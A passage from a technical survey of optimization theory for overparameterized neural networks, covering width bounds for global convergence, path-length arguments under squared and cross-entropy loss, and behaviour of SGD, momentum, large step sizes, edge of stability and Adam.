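n²⁴ D¹² / Δ⁸

for a network with one output, up to logarithms. Gradient descent then brings the loss below ε within about (n⁶D²/Δ²) log(1/ε) steps. They train only the hidden layers and leave the input and output layers at their random values. Their reason is that if all layers train together, then for some choices of scale training behaves as if only the last layer moved, which is a convex problem and not a test of deep learning. The same method covers convolutional networks and residual networks.

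They aimed to prove the first bound polynomial in both n and D, and say they did not try to reduce the powers. They attribute most of the large powers to ReLU's lack of smoothness.

*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the two-layer method of tracking the tangent kernel matrix to deep networks with smooth activations and every layer trained. For fully connected networks, the proof needs a width of order n⁴ × 2^(O(D)), a bound that can grow by a constant factor with each added layer.

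In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. For these networks, the proof requires a width of only n⁴D². It scales each correction by c/D, so a disturbance can grow by a factor of about 1 + c/D per layer. Over D layers, the total growth is about (1 + c/D)^D, which never exceeds e^c, however deep the network is. Both bounds leave out factors that depend on the data.

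Du, Lee and colleagues took the exponential gap between plain and residual networks as theoretical support for residual connections, which engineers had introduced because very deep networks were hard to train. Allen-Zhu and colleagues disagreed, because their bound is polynomial in depth for both kinds of network. At least with ReLU, then, the gap comes from the method of proof. They also objected that the factors omitted from Du, Lee and colleagues' bounds include the smallest eigenvalue of a complicated kernel matrix. Du, Lee and colleagues prove that this eigenvalue is positive, but not how fast it shrinks with n and D.

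Du, Lee and colleagues reasonably argued, however, that the power of n matters much more than the dependence on depth. VGG, a well-known image classifier, has 16 layers, while the ImageNet collection has about a million images. If the constant per layer is 2, n⁴ × 2^D is about 7 × 10²⁸ for these values. The ReLU bound is about 10¹⁵⁸, even before the factor for Δ.

Zou, Cao, Zhou and Gu published a third result at about the same time, also for deep ReLU networks. They concentrated on other losses, such as the hinge loss used in classification, so the width they require is hard to compare with the widths in the other two results.

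### From n²⁴ to n⁸

Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, kept the network, data assumptions and algorithm of Allen-Zhu and colleagues and reduced the width to order

n⁸ D¹² / Δ⁴

One of the improvements is a sharper estimate of path length. Suppose that the PL condition ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL holds in the region, and that the switching term is small enough for each step to lower the loss by at least half of η‖∇L‖². Let L_k be the loss after k steps. Then

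√L_k − √L_(k+1) = (L_k − L_(k+1)) / (√L_k + √L_(k+1)) ≥ η‖∇L‖² / (4√L_k)

The inequality holds because the denominator is at most 2√L_k. By the PL condition, ‖∇L‖/√L_k is at least √(2μ), which leaves

√L_k − √L_(k+1) ≥ (√(2μ)/4) × η‖∇L‖

The last factor, η‖∇L‖, is the length of the step. Summing the inequalities cancels all the intermediate losses, so the path is at most √(8L₀/μ) long. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi obtained the same bound for smooth losses under the PL condition, and here it holds for a loss with kinks.

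Allen-Zhu and colleagues had instead bounded each step by the largest possible gradient and summed these bounds assuming the slowest possible decay. Their estimate is the deep-network counterpart of β‖r₀‖/α², the looser of the two path bounds for squared loss, and the new estimate corresponds to ‖r₀‖/α.

Zou and Gu tightened the analysis of the region in the same way. Progress per step is proportional to ‖∇L‖², and the switching term is proportional to E√L‖∇L‖. Dividing both by ‖∇L‖ before comparing them gives a weaker condition on ω than bounding ‖∇L‖ from above on one side and from below on the other.

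Zou and Gu improved the lower bound on the gradient by a factor of n, the number of training examples. Earlier proofs used only the units whose activity was sensitive to one chosen example. Zou and Gu showed that the sets of such units for different examples do not overlap, which let them use all n sets.

The condition number κ = (β/α)² puts these changes on one scale. Near the start, β² is of order nm. The older lower bound on the gradient makes κ of order n³/Δ, and the newer one makes it n²/Δ. The original argument allows a distance ω of order κ⁻³D⁻⁶ and bounds the path by κ/√m. Requiring the path to be shorter than ω gives

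m ≥ κ⁸D¹² = n²⁴D¹²/Δ⁸

The newer argument allows ω of order κ^(−3/2)D⁻⁶ and bounds the path by √(κ/m), so

m ≥ κ⁴D¹² = n⁸D¹²/Δ⁴

The shorter path alone would have reduced the required width only from n²⁴ to n²¹. Enlarging the region as well reduces it to n¹², and the better gradient bound reduces it further to n⁸. The number of steps also fell, from order n⁶ to order n².

Zou and Gu's result for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of B examples, is weaker because it needs a width of order n¹⁷D¹²/(B⁴Δ⁸). A step based on a few examples may raise the total loss, so the proof can no longer use the cancelling sum, and the bound on the path length grows from order n/√m to order n^(5/2)/√(Bm).

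### How a small Hessian gives a PL condition

For smooth activations, Liu and colleagues derive good geometry near the start more transparently, from the Hessian of the network's output. In a two-layer network, the norm of this Hessian shrinks like 1/√m as the width m grows. The same is true of deep networks with a linear output layer, within any fixed distance R of the random starting weights.

The Hessian measures how fast the Jacobian J changes. If its spectral norm is at most H for every training example, then each row of J changes by at most HR within distance R of the start, and J as a whole changes by at most √n HR. The tangent kernel matrix therefore changes by at most 2β√n HR, where β bounds the singular values of J. No eigenvalue of the matrix can move by more than that. If the smallest eigenvalue starts at λ₀, it therefore stays above μ throughout the ball as long as

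H ≤ (λ₀ − μ) / (2β√n R)

The squared loss then satisfies the PL condition with constant μ in the ball. Because H shrinks with width, this holds for a ball of any radius once the network is wide enough. If R = 2β‖r₀‖/μ, the ball contains the whole path of gradient descent, which converges geometrically to a solution inside it.

The argument also covers wide networks with a nonlinear output, whose kernel may change during training. Suppose the slope of the output function is always at least ρ in absolute value. Then the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least ρ² times its value with a linear output, so the PL condition still holds, but with a smaller constant.

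Liu and colleagues expect the PL condition to hold well beyond the ball. They argue, by counting equations, that the weights at which the kernel matrix is singular typically form a set with p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the full space. In the two-weight model f(θ) = θ₁θ₂ with one example, that set is a single point, the origin. With a million weights and a thousand examples, it would have 999,001 fewer dimensions. This argument is heuristic and doesn't show how small the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at a typical point, but it makes it less surprising that training seldom reaches weights where the kernel is singular.

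As a source of widths, the method is crude. For a network with h hidden layers, Liu and colleagues bound the Hessian by order R^(3h)/√m, which leads to a required width of order

n R^(6h+2) / (λ₀ − μ)²

The required width grows faster than the single factor of n in front, because R grows with the initial residual, which typically grows like √n. Even if β and μ stayed constant, the width would grow like n^(3h+2), which is n⁵ for one hidden layer and n³² for ten. A direct calculation for one hidden layer gave a requirement of only n²/λ₀².

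### One wide layer is enough

All of these theorems assume that every hidden layer is wide, but image classifiers are often wide near the input and narrower towards the output. Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, proved convergence for networks of that shape. The first hidden layer must have at least n units, and from the second layer on, the widths must never increase. These later layers can have a fixed width, such as ten units each, however large the dataset is.

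The proof concentrates on the second weight matrix, which acts on the outputs of the wide layer. Let F be the matrix of those outputs, with one row per training example. The gradient with respect to the second weight matrix has length at least

σ(F) × (product of the smallest singular values of the later layers) × ‖r‖

where σ(F) is the smallest singular value of F, and the product includes the slopes of the activation function. With n or more units in the first layer, the n rows of F can be linearly independent, so that σ(F) is positive. The narrowing shape ensures that no part of the error disappears on its way back from the output. The activation must be smooth with a slope between some γ > 0 and 1, which excludes ReLU but allows smoothed versions of leaky ReLU, whose slope is small but positive for negative inputs.

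As long as none of these singular values reaches zero, the gradient vanishes only at a perfect fit. Nguyen and Mondelli show that none does, because the training path is short. The kernel need not approach a limit, and with layers of constant width it generally has none.

A width of exactly n is enough only if the second layer's weights start tiny and the later layers' weights start large. The later layers then amplify small changes in the second layer's weights, so the network can fit the labels while the first layer hardly changes. This makes training close to linear regression on the first layer's random outputs, so the result is less interesting. With Xavier initialisation, a common scheme in which the variance of each weight is one over the number of inputs to the unit, the first layer needs order n² × 2^(O(D)) units for typical random data.

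Width is a poor measure of size for deep networks, because two neighbouring layers of m units have m² weights between them. Layers of about √n units therefore provide n weights, roughly one per equation. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) showed that gradient descent can train a deep network whose number of parameters grows only linearly with n, and that this rate cannot be improved by more than a logarithmic factor.

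Later results came closer to this limit. In 2021 Quynh Nguyen extended the single-wide-layer method to deep ReLU networks, with a width of order n³ under a standard initialisation. In 2022 Bombari, Amani and Mondelli proved convergence for deep networks with smooth activations and as few as order √n units per layer, up to logarithmic factors. For shallow networks with all layers trained from standard starting weights, Song and co-authors brought the required width below order n² in 2021. Wu and co-authors showed in 2023 that a width of order n² is enough for a shallow transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

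| Result | Year | Setting | Activation | Order of the width | Power of n at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | 2018 | All hidden layers wide | ReLU | n²⁴D¹²/Δ⁸ | 10⁷² |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | 2018 | All hidden layers wide | Smooth | n⁴ × 2^(O(D)) | 10¹² |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | 2018 | Residual network | Smooth | n⁴D² | 10¹² |
| Zou and Gu | 2019 | All hidden layers wide | ReLU | n⁸D¹²/Δ⁴ | 10²⁴ |
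| Nguyen and Mondelli | 2020 | One wide layer, special start | Smooth | n | 10³ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | 2020 | One wide layer, Xavier start | Smooth | n² × 2^(O(D)) | 10⁶ |
| Nguyen | 2021 | One wide layer | ReLU | n³ | 10⁹ |
| Bombari and co-authors | 2022 | All layers narrower than n | Smooth | √n | about 30 |

The last column includes only the power of n and leaves out constants, logarithms and all other factors. For D = 10 and Δ = 0.1, those factors raise the 2018 ReLU bound to 10⁹² and Zou and Gu's bound to 10⁴⁰.

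### How much of the width was needed?

The two ReLU bounds in the table that require all layers to be wide can be compared most directly, because they concern the same networks, data and algorithm. The bound fell from 10⁷² to 10²⁴ because the proof improved, so at least 48 of the original 72 orders of magnitude came from the earlier proof. All the theorems give sufficient conditions, and none shows that a narrower network would fail.

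The other rows are harder to compare. Going from ReLU to a smooth activation removes the switching term, and a special start can replace much of the width that other proofs need. Some powers of n may also be hidden in the data-dependent factors. For two-layer ReLU networks, Zou and Gu note that λ₀ is at least of order Δ/n². If it is that small, the earlier two-layer bound of n⁶/λ₀⁴ becomes n¹⁴/Δ⁴. For typical random inputs, however, Nguyen and Mondelli show that λ₀ stays above a positive constant, provided that the number of examples grows no faster than a power of the input dimension. A bound such as "width n²" therefore means little without the assumptions about the data.

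With a million training examples, n⁸ is 10⁴⁸, and even a layer of width n has a million units. A layer of width √n has 1,000, which is ordinary. Judged by parameter count alone, practical networks are well within the range the theory covers, since wide residual networks can have about 100 times as many parameters as training examples, as Du, Lee and colleagues point out. But a small exponent doesn't guarantee a small width, because the constants and data-dependent factors can be large.

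Real training also leaves the region that the 2018 proofs cover. Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained VGG and residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and at several points plotted the loss along the gradient and along the direction in which the loss curved downwards most. The weights had often moved farther than the theory allows, but the gradient was still large enough that following it lowered the loss.

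## Do paths stay short with other losses and training algorithms?

Most of the proofs so far concern squared loss and gradient descent that uses every training example at every step. In practice, people usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss, using algorithms that estimate the gradient from small batches, add momentum or adaptive step sizes, and often take larger steps than the theorems allow. Each of these changes can lengthen the path, and some can make it infinite.

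### Cross-entropy loss has no finite minimum

For two classes labelled +1 and −1, cross-entropy is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y f(x; θ) is positive when the prediction has the right sign. The loss falls towards zero as z grows but never reaches it. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning some linear model classifies every example correctly. Multiplying that model's weights by 10 makes every z ten times as large and lowers the loss, so no finite weights can be a minimum.

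Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with a small enough step size, gradient descent on linearly separable data drives the loss to zero and the norm of the weights to infinity. Moving the weights in the direction of a separating vector lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent on a smooth loss makes the gradient tend to zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without bound.

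The full path is therefore infinitely long. What can be bounded is the distance needed to bring the loss down to some target ε. Suppose that the gradient norm is at least γ times the loss along the path. Under gradient flow,

dℒ/dt = −‖∇ℒ‖² ≤ −γℒ‖∇ℒ‖

Dividing by ℒ gives

d(log ℒ)/dt ≤ −γ‖∇ℒ‖

and ‖∇ℒ‖ is the speed of the weights. Integrating until the loss reaches ε gives

path length ≤ log(ℒ₀/ε)/γ

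For γ = 0.1, ℒ₀ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 46. Each further tenfold reduction in the loss adds at most 23. Under the PL condition, √ℒ falls by a minimum amount per unit of distance, so it must reach zero within a finite distance. Here log ℒ falls by a minimum amount per unit of distance instead, and it can keep falling forever.

The constant γ is a margin. Suppose moving the weights in some unit direction u raises z on every example at a rate of at least γ. Each example's exponential loss e^(−z) then falls at a rate of at least γ times its value. The average loss ℒ therefore falls at a rate of at least γℒ, so the gradient norm must be at least γℒ. For the logistic loss, the same argument gives at least 0.72γℒ once the model classifies every example correctly.

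### The weights grow with the logarithm of time

Soudry and colleagues found how fast the weights of a linear model grow. For almost every separable dataset, after t steps they are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a bounded term

where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives z ≥ 1 on every example. Its length is 1/γ, where γ is the largest margin that any unit vector achieves. The loss falls like 1/t, so reaching loss ε takes a time of order 1/ε and leaves the weights with a norm of about log(1/ε)/γ. This agrees with the leading term of the path-length bound. For γ = 0.1, the growing term is about 138 after a million steps and 276 after a trillion.

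In a linear model with exponential loss, gradient flow from zero takes a path close to the shortest possible. At least one of the n examples has z ≤ γ‖w‖, so reaching an average loss of ε requires a norm ‖w‖ of at least log(1/(nε))/γ. With 100 examples and ε = 10⁻⁶, gradient flow travels at most 1.5 times this minimum distance.

The direction of the weights converges even though their norm does not. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest z contribute much to the gradient, and together they turn the weights towards ŵ. The error in direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so the classifier may still be changing when the loss is already tiny.

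The logarithm comes from the exponential tail of the loss. If the loss fell like 1/z instead, reaching ε = 0.01 would require z to be about 100 on a typical example, rather than about 4.6. The tail also affects the direction of gradient descent. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent converges to the direction of ŵ for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of z, but not for losses with heavier tails.

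### Why the required width can be polylogarithmic

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, apply a margin to the two-layer ReLU network scaled by 1/√m with fixed output weights. If the margin stays fixed, the width they require grows only as a power of the logarithms of n and 1/ε.

The squared-loss proofs require the smallest singular value of J to be positive, because the residual can have any combination of signs. Under logistic loss, each example contributes to the gradient with the sign of its label, so the gradient only has to stay large for combinations with those signs. For two inputs 1° apart, λ₀ is 0.003 whatever the labels are. The margin of the infinite-width kernel is 0.71 if the labels agree, because the same change in the weights improves both predictions, but only 0.038 if they differ.

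Ji and Telgarsky's separation assumption limits how much each hidden unit contributes. Under this assumption, every possible starting weight vector has an assigned direction of movement, of length at most 1. If all the units of an infinitely wide network move in their assigned directions, with the appropriate signs and scaling, z rises at a rate of at least γ on every training example. In a finite network, this rate is an average over m independent units. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in this average is at most √(2 log(n/δ)/m) on all n examples at once, so the width only has to grow with log n to preserve the margin at the start.

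Let A = 4(√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε))/γ. This is how far the weights would have to move in the assigned directions for the network's linear approximation to have a loss well below ε. The theorem requires

m ≥ 4096A²/γ⁶

and a step size η of at most 1. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the average loss over the first 2A²/(ηε) steps is then at most ε, and no unit moves farther than 4A/(γ√m).

Training takes about 1/ε steps. Earlier proofs added up the gradients using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so their bound on how far the weights move grew with the square root of the number of steps, and the width they required was polynomial in 1/ε. Ji and Telgarsky instead compare the weights with a fixed reference point, at distance A or less from the start. Each step makes progress in the assigned directions in proportion to the size of the errors, and the comparison limits the total progress to order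 A. The total path length is therefore at most 4A/γ, which grows only like log(1/ε).

The power γ⁶ comes from ReLU units that switch on or off. As in the squared-loss proof, if no unit moves farther than R, at most a fraction of order R of the units can switch on or off for any one example. Each unit that switches changes the linear approximation by at most R/√m, so together they change it by at most order √m R². With R = 4A/(γ√m), this is of order A²/(γ²√m). This total must be small compared with Aγ, the improvement from the margin, so m must be at least of order A²/γ⁶.

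With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the explicit requirement is about 7 × 10¹⁴ hidden units for 1,000 examples and about 9 × 10¹⁴ for a million. The required width hardly depends on the size of the dataset, but it is far too large to be practical.

### The margin may hide a dependence on n

Since A contains a factor of 1/γ, the width grows like 1/γ⁸ as the margin shrinks. Ji and Telgarsky show that the margin is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, but it may shrink as n grows. If the labels are random, with probability 0.9 the kernel's margin is at most 1/√(20n), so the required width is at least of order n⁴. The theorem therefore gives a polylogarithmic width only when the labels are related to the inputs in a way that lets the kernel separate them with a large margin.

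For linearly separable data with margin γ₀, Ji and Telgarsky's γ is at least γ₀/2. They also study a dataset of 2^d points in which the label is the exclusive-or of two coordinates and the other coordinates are noise. For this dataset, γ is at least 1/(60d), so it shrinks no faster than 1/log n even if the training set contains all the points. But for d = 20, or about a million points, this bound still allows 1/γ⁸ to be as large as 4 × 10²⁴.

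This kind of proof cannot avoid some dependence on the margin. If the width is at most √(d − 2)/4 and d is at least 20, then with probability ½ no movement of the weights separates four particular points of that dataset to first order. Gradient descent might still fit them by changing the network's features during training.

*How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* carries the result over to deep networks.

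The 2019 paper keeps the width polylogarithmic in n and 1/ε under a similar separation assumption. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduced the width's dependence on depth from D²² to D¹⁶, so the required width is of order D¹⁶/γ⁸ up to logarithms. For smooth activations, *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) requires a width that grows like (1/γ)^(6D+4). With D = 10 and γ = 0.1, these factors are 10²⁴ and 10⁶⁴.

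### Infinite in length, finite in direction

All these theorems fix the target loss ε before choosing the width. If training continues indefinitely at a fixed width, the weights eventually leave any region around the start. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that the weights divided by their norm still trace a path of finite length on the unit sphere. The direction of the weights therefore converges, as do the normalised values of z.

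The theorem covers gradient flow on networks where multiplying all the weights by a positive factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, such as deep ReLU networks without biases or skip connections. It applies once the total loss is below the loss of one example on the decision boundary, which implies that every training example is classified correctly. It has no condition on the width or the starting weights. It does require a technical condition that excludes functions with endless oscillations, because on some smooth losses the direction of the weights spirals for ever.

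### Random examples can increase the error

Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses only a few examples, so it can raise the total error while moving the weights farther from the start. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's deterministic proof does not apply here, because it relies on the residual plus a multiple of the displacement never increasing.

Their stochastic theorem concerns squared loss and one random example per step. Suppose that, in a ball of radius ν‖r₀‖/α around the start, the singular values of J lie between α and β, J varies little, and every row of J has length at most B. If ν is at least 3 and the step size η is at most α²/(νβ²B²), then the weights never leave the ball, with probability at least

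1 − (4/ν)(β/α)^(1/p)

As long as they stay inside, the expected squared residual shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηα²/(2n) per step.

With many parameters, (β/α)^(1/p) is almost exactly 1, so the probability is about 1 − 4/ν. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee unless ν exceeds 4. A probability of 90% requires a radius of about 40‖r₀‖/α, and 99% requires about 400‖r₀‖/α. The radius scales with ‖r₀‖/α, as it does for gradient descent, but keeping it small means accepting a considerable chance of failure.

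Oymak and Soltanolkotabi track an average of the distances from the current weights to many points near the start. A single step can increase this average, but the proof controls it in expectation. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on the accumulated effect of random steps, would have given a guarantee that holds with much higher probability, but it would have required very small steps. Their method allows steps large enough that n single-example updates reduce the error about as much as one full gradient step, apart from factors of β/α.

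The theorem bounds displacement, but its convergence rate also implies a bound on path length. The average step length is at most ηB‖r‖/√n, and summing this over the geometric decay gives an expected path length of at most 4√n B‖r₀‖/α² while the weights remain in the ball. The sum is finite because the model can fit every example, so the random steps shrink to zero with the error. If two examples instead have the same input, 1, but labels 0 and 1, a linear model with one weight has an average error of at least ½ whatever the weight, so each step adds at least η/2 to the expected path length. With a fixed step size, the weight can stay near ½ forever while its path grows without limit.

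### Momentum can circle the minimum

Momentum algorithms give the weights a velocity, so earlier gradients continue to affect later steps. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method is a well-known example. With infinitely small steps it becomes the Nesterov flow,

ẍ + (3/t)ẋ + ∇f(x) = 0

where each dot denotes a derivative with respect to time. This describes a ball rolling on the graph of f with friction that fades as time passes. The flow converges to a minimiser of any differentiable convex function that has one, but Ryu shows that it may travel an infinite distance on the way.

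His example is a convex function in the plane. Near its minimum at the origin, it depends only on the distance r from the origin, and its slope is 1/(−log r). The graph looks almost like the tip of a cone, but the slope falls slowly to zero at the origin, so the function is differentiable there. Farther out, an extra term on one side gives the moving point some rotation.

Once the point is close to the origin, the gradient points directly away from the origin and exerts no turning force. Friction makes the angular momentum decay as 1/t³, so the sideways speed is κ/(t³r), where κ is a constant and r is the distance from the origin. Since r shrinks at least as fast as log t/t², up to a constant, the sideways speed is at least of order 1/(t log t). The integral of this speed is infinite, so the point travels an infinite distance as it keeps circling towards the minimum.

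An internal model at OpenAI produced all the proofs, and Ryu worked through them and edited them for clarity.

The lower bound on the distance grows only like log log t, which increases by about 2.3 between t = 10¹⁰ and t = 10¹⁰⁰. Ryu's estimates also imply that the length of the path up to time t is at most of order log t, so the infinite length would hardly be noticeable in a run of ordinary duration.

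Gradient flow on the same function goes straight to the minimum once it is near, and reaches it in finite time. The function also satisfies the PL condition on any bounded region around the minimum. So the PL condition, which bounds the path length of gradient flow, is not enough to bound that of Nesterov flow. However, Ryu's function has infinite curvature at the origin, so the example does not show whether the PL condition would be enough if the gradient changed at a bounded rate.

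Nesterov flow always has a finite path on quadratic losses. Ryu solves the equation separately in each direction of curvature and finds that the distance travelled is at most a constant times the starting distance in that direction, with the same constant for every curvature. With q nonzero curvatures, the whole path is at most a constant times √q times the straight-line distance, as it is for gradient flow. A lazily trained network with squared loss has a nearly quadratic loss, which suggests that its path would also be finite with momentum, but the theorem does not cover that case.

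### Large steps can throw the weights far away

On a quadratic loss with curvature S, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS. If η is greater than 2/S, the weights overshoot by more each time and the loss grows without limit. Neural networks can still train with larger step sizes than this because the curvature of their loss can change.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain how with a model that has one hidden layer, no activation function and one training example with input 1 and label 0. Its prediction is f = u·v/√m, where u and v are vectors of m weights. The tangent kernel is the single number Λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, which measures the curvature of the loss. One step of gradient descent changes the two quantities to

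f_new = (1 − ηΛ + η²f²/m) f

Λ_new = Λ + (ηf²/m)(ηΛ − 4)

These equations are exact. If η is below 2/Λ at the start, f shrinks quickly and a wide network's Λ hardly changes, which is lazy training. If η is between 2/Λ and 4/Λ, f grows at first, reaching order √m after about log m steps. Λ then falls substantially, by the second equation, and once it is below 2/η, f shrinks to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this growth and decline the catapult effect. If η is above 4/Λ, training diverges.

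For example, suppose m = 1,000, the starting prediction is 1, the starting Λ is 2 and η = 1.5. Training can converge only after Λ falls below 2/η ≈ 1.33.

| Step | Prediction f | Curvature Λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The loss rises from 0.5 to 185 before it falls. The weights travel about 112 and end 33.6 from their starting point, so the path is more than three times as long as the displacement. With very small steps, the displacement would have been 0.71.

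The difference increases with width. The norm of the weights is √(mΛ), so if Λ falls by a fixed fraction, the weights must move a distance of order √m, compared with order 1 in lazy training. A catapult therefore changes the weights by a substantial fraction of their norm even in a very wide network. This is consistent with the theorems on infinite width, because they apply when the number of steps stays fixed as the width grows, and a catapult takes about log m steps.

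Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three regimes in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared loss. For ReLU networks, the largest usable step size was about 12/Λ instead of 4/Λ. They estimate the catapult happens within about the first 100 steps in practical networks. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds a similar effect in deep linear networks with logistic and exponential losses, depending on how the data are separated.

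### Oscillation at the edge of stability

Training can also start below the threshold and reach it later. The sharpness S, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, tends to rise while a neural network trains. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss and step size η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps, then stayed near that value. The loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over longer ones. This regime is known as the edge of stability.

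The weights don't diverge because the oscillation itself reduces the sharpness. Suppose they are a distance x from their local average, in the direction u of greatest curvature. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term makes the weights oscillate. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss and moves the weights in a direction that lowers the sharpness. It is negligible while x is small but grows with x², so a large enough oscillation brings the sharpness back below 2/η and then dies down.

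At the threshold, 1 − ηS equals −1, so each step takes x to −x. This adds 2|x| to the path length, and the next step cancels the displacement. If |x| were typically 0.1, a thousand steps would add about 200 to the path length and almost nothing to the displacement.

Cohen and colleagues average out these oscillations. Over many steps the average of x is zero, but the average of x² is some positive σ². The averaged weights follow the central flow,

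dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

with σ² chosen to hold the sharpness at exactly 2/η. The choice amounts to removing from the gradient the part that would make the sharpness rise. When several curvatures reach the threshold together, a matrix of variances replaces σ². If none has reached it, the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

In the experiments, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from the path of gradient flow. The squared gradient norm was much smaller along the central flow than at the actual weights. Since each step's length is η times the gradient norm, most of the measured path length in this regime comes from oscillation.

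The loss always falls along the central flow, but that alone does not bound the flow's length. To bound it, the earlier calculation would need the gradient to satisfy the PL inequality even without the part that raises the sharpness. That part can be most of the gradient, so a PL condition on the original loss is not enough.

The central flow is derived informally, and the evidence for it is that its predictions are accurate on a variety of networks. They become less accurate with very large steps and sudden spikes in the loss, and errors are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The derivation also assumes that every step uses the full dataset. Averaging the path of stochastic gradient descent in the same way remains an open problem.

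### Adam may keep moving for ever

Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying all the gradients by a constant therefore has almost no effect on the steps. This means Adam's steps may not shrink as the gradient does, unlike the steps in plain gradient descent.

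Bock and Weiß (2022), in *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer*, show that this can prevent convergence even for the loss ½cw² with a single weight. If η is the learning rate and b is the fraction of the gradient average that carries over from one step to the next, then Adam has a cycle that alternates between

w = ±(η/2)(1 − b)/(1 + b)

This formula leaves out Adam's correction for its initial averages and the small constant that prevents division by zero. Bock and Weiß prove that, except at isolated values of c, similar cycles exist when that constant is small enough, and that some runs with the correction approach them.

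With η = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the weight alternates between about 0.167 and −0.167. In an experiment with these values, it started almost exactly at the minimum and ended in this cycle. Each step covers about 0.333, so a thousand steps cover about 333, while the weight stays within about 0.167 of the minimum. No bound based on the starting error could limit the length of this path.

With Adam's usual settings, the two-point cycle is unstable, so a run is unlikely to settle into it. But in one experiment with those settings, Bock and Weiß found a longer cycle around the minimum.

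The size of the two-point cycle is proportional to the learning rate. *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms* (2018) likewise finds that Adam reaches a neighbourhood of the minimum whose radius depends on the learning rate, and concludes that the rate must decay for the weights to converge. Even then the path may be infinitely long, because the step lengths add up to infinity if they shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k is the step number.

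## How far do real networks move?

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested their theorem on a network trained with Adam, which the theorem does not cover. The network was LeNet, a small image classifier with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. They trained it on either 500 or 5,000 MNIST digits, using squared loss as in the theorem, although cross-entropy is more common for this task. Each run took 1,000 steps on batches of 100 images. They ran each experiment 20 times, each time with new starting weights and a new selection of images.

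The experiments measured the normalised misfit, ‖r‖/‖r₀‖, and the relative displacement of each layer at every step. With 500 examples, the misfit fell linearly with displacement until it reached about 0.2. The curves then levelled off, most visibly for the output layer, so each further reduction in misfit took more movement. With 5,000 examples, they began to level off earlier, at a misfit of about 0.4. At a misfit of 0.2, the output layer had moved by 0.25 of its starting norm with 500 examples and 0.5 with 5,000.

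The theorem only bounds the displacement at any given misfit between two limits, so the curve may be a straight line but need not be. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi suggest that the curves level off because the Jacobian becomes worse conditioned as the network overfits, but a constant Jacobian can produce the same shape. This happens in the earlier regression with perpendicular inputs of lengths 1 and 10 if both labels are 10. The weights first move a distance of about 1, which removes the error on the long input and lowers the normalised misfit from 1 to 0.71. They then move a further distance of about 10 to remove the rest of the error.

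With 500 examples, the network classified every training image correctly by about step 200. Over the remaining 800 steps, its outputs moved closer to the exact labels, and the misfit was about 0.05 at the end.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also tested plain gradient descent, which is closer to the theorem's setting. They used a low-rank regression model, f(X; Θ) = trace(ΘᵀXΘ), where X is a random 100 × 100 matrix and Θ is a 100 × 4 matrix of weights. They fitted these 400 weights to between 25 and 200 random labels of ±1. The relationship between misfit and relative displacement was again nearly linear, and the weights moved farther when there were more labels. Results varied little between runs, though with 200 labels they varied noticeably more as the misfit approached zero.

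### Width, sample size and noisy labels

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured displacement without dividing it by the starting norm. They used stochastic gradient descent to train networks with four hidden layers of equal width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment with cross-entropy, they stopped training once the output for the correct class was at least 10 higher than any other output on 99% of the training images. Weights trained with cross-entropy would keep growing without a stopping rule of this kind, so displacements are comparable only when one is used.

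Displacement mostly stayed constant or fell as the width m increased, apart from a slight rise at some very large widths. The starting norm of these networks grows like √m, so if displacement is constant, relative displacement falls like 1/√m.

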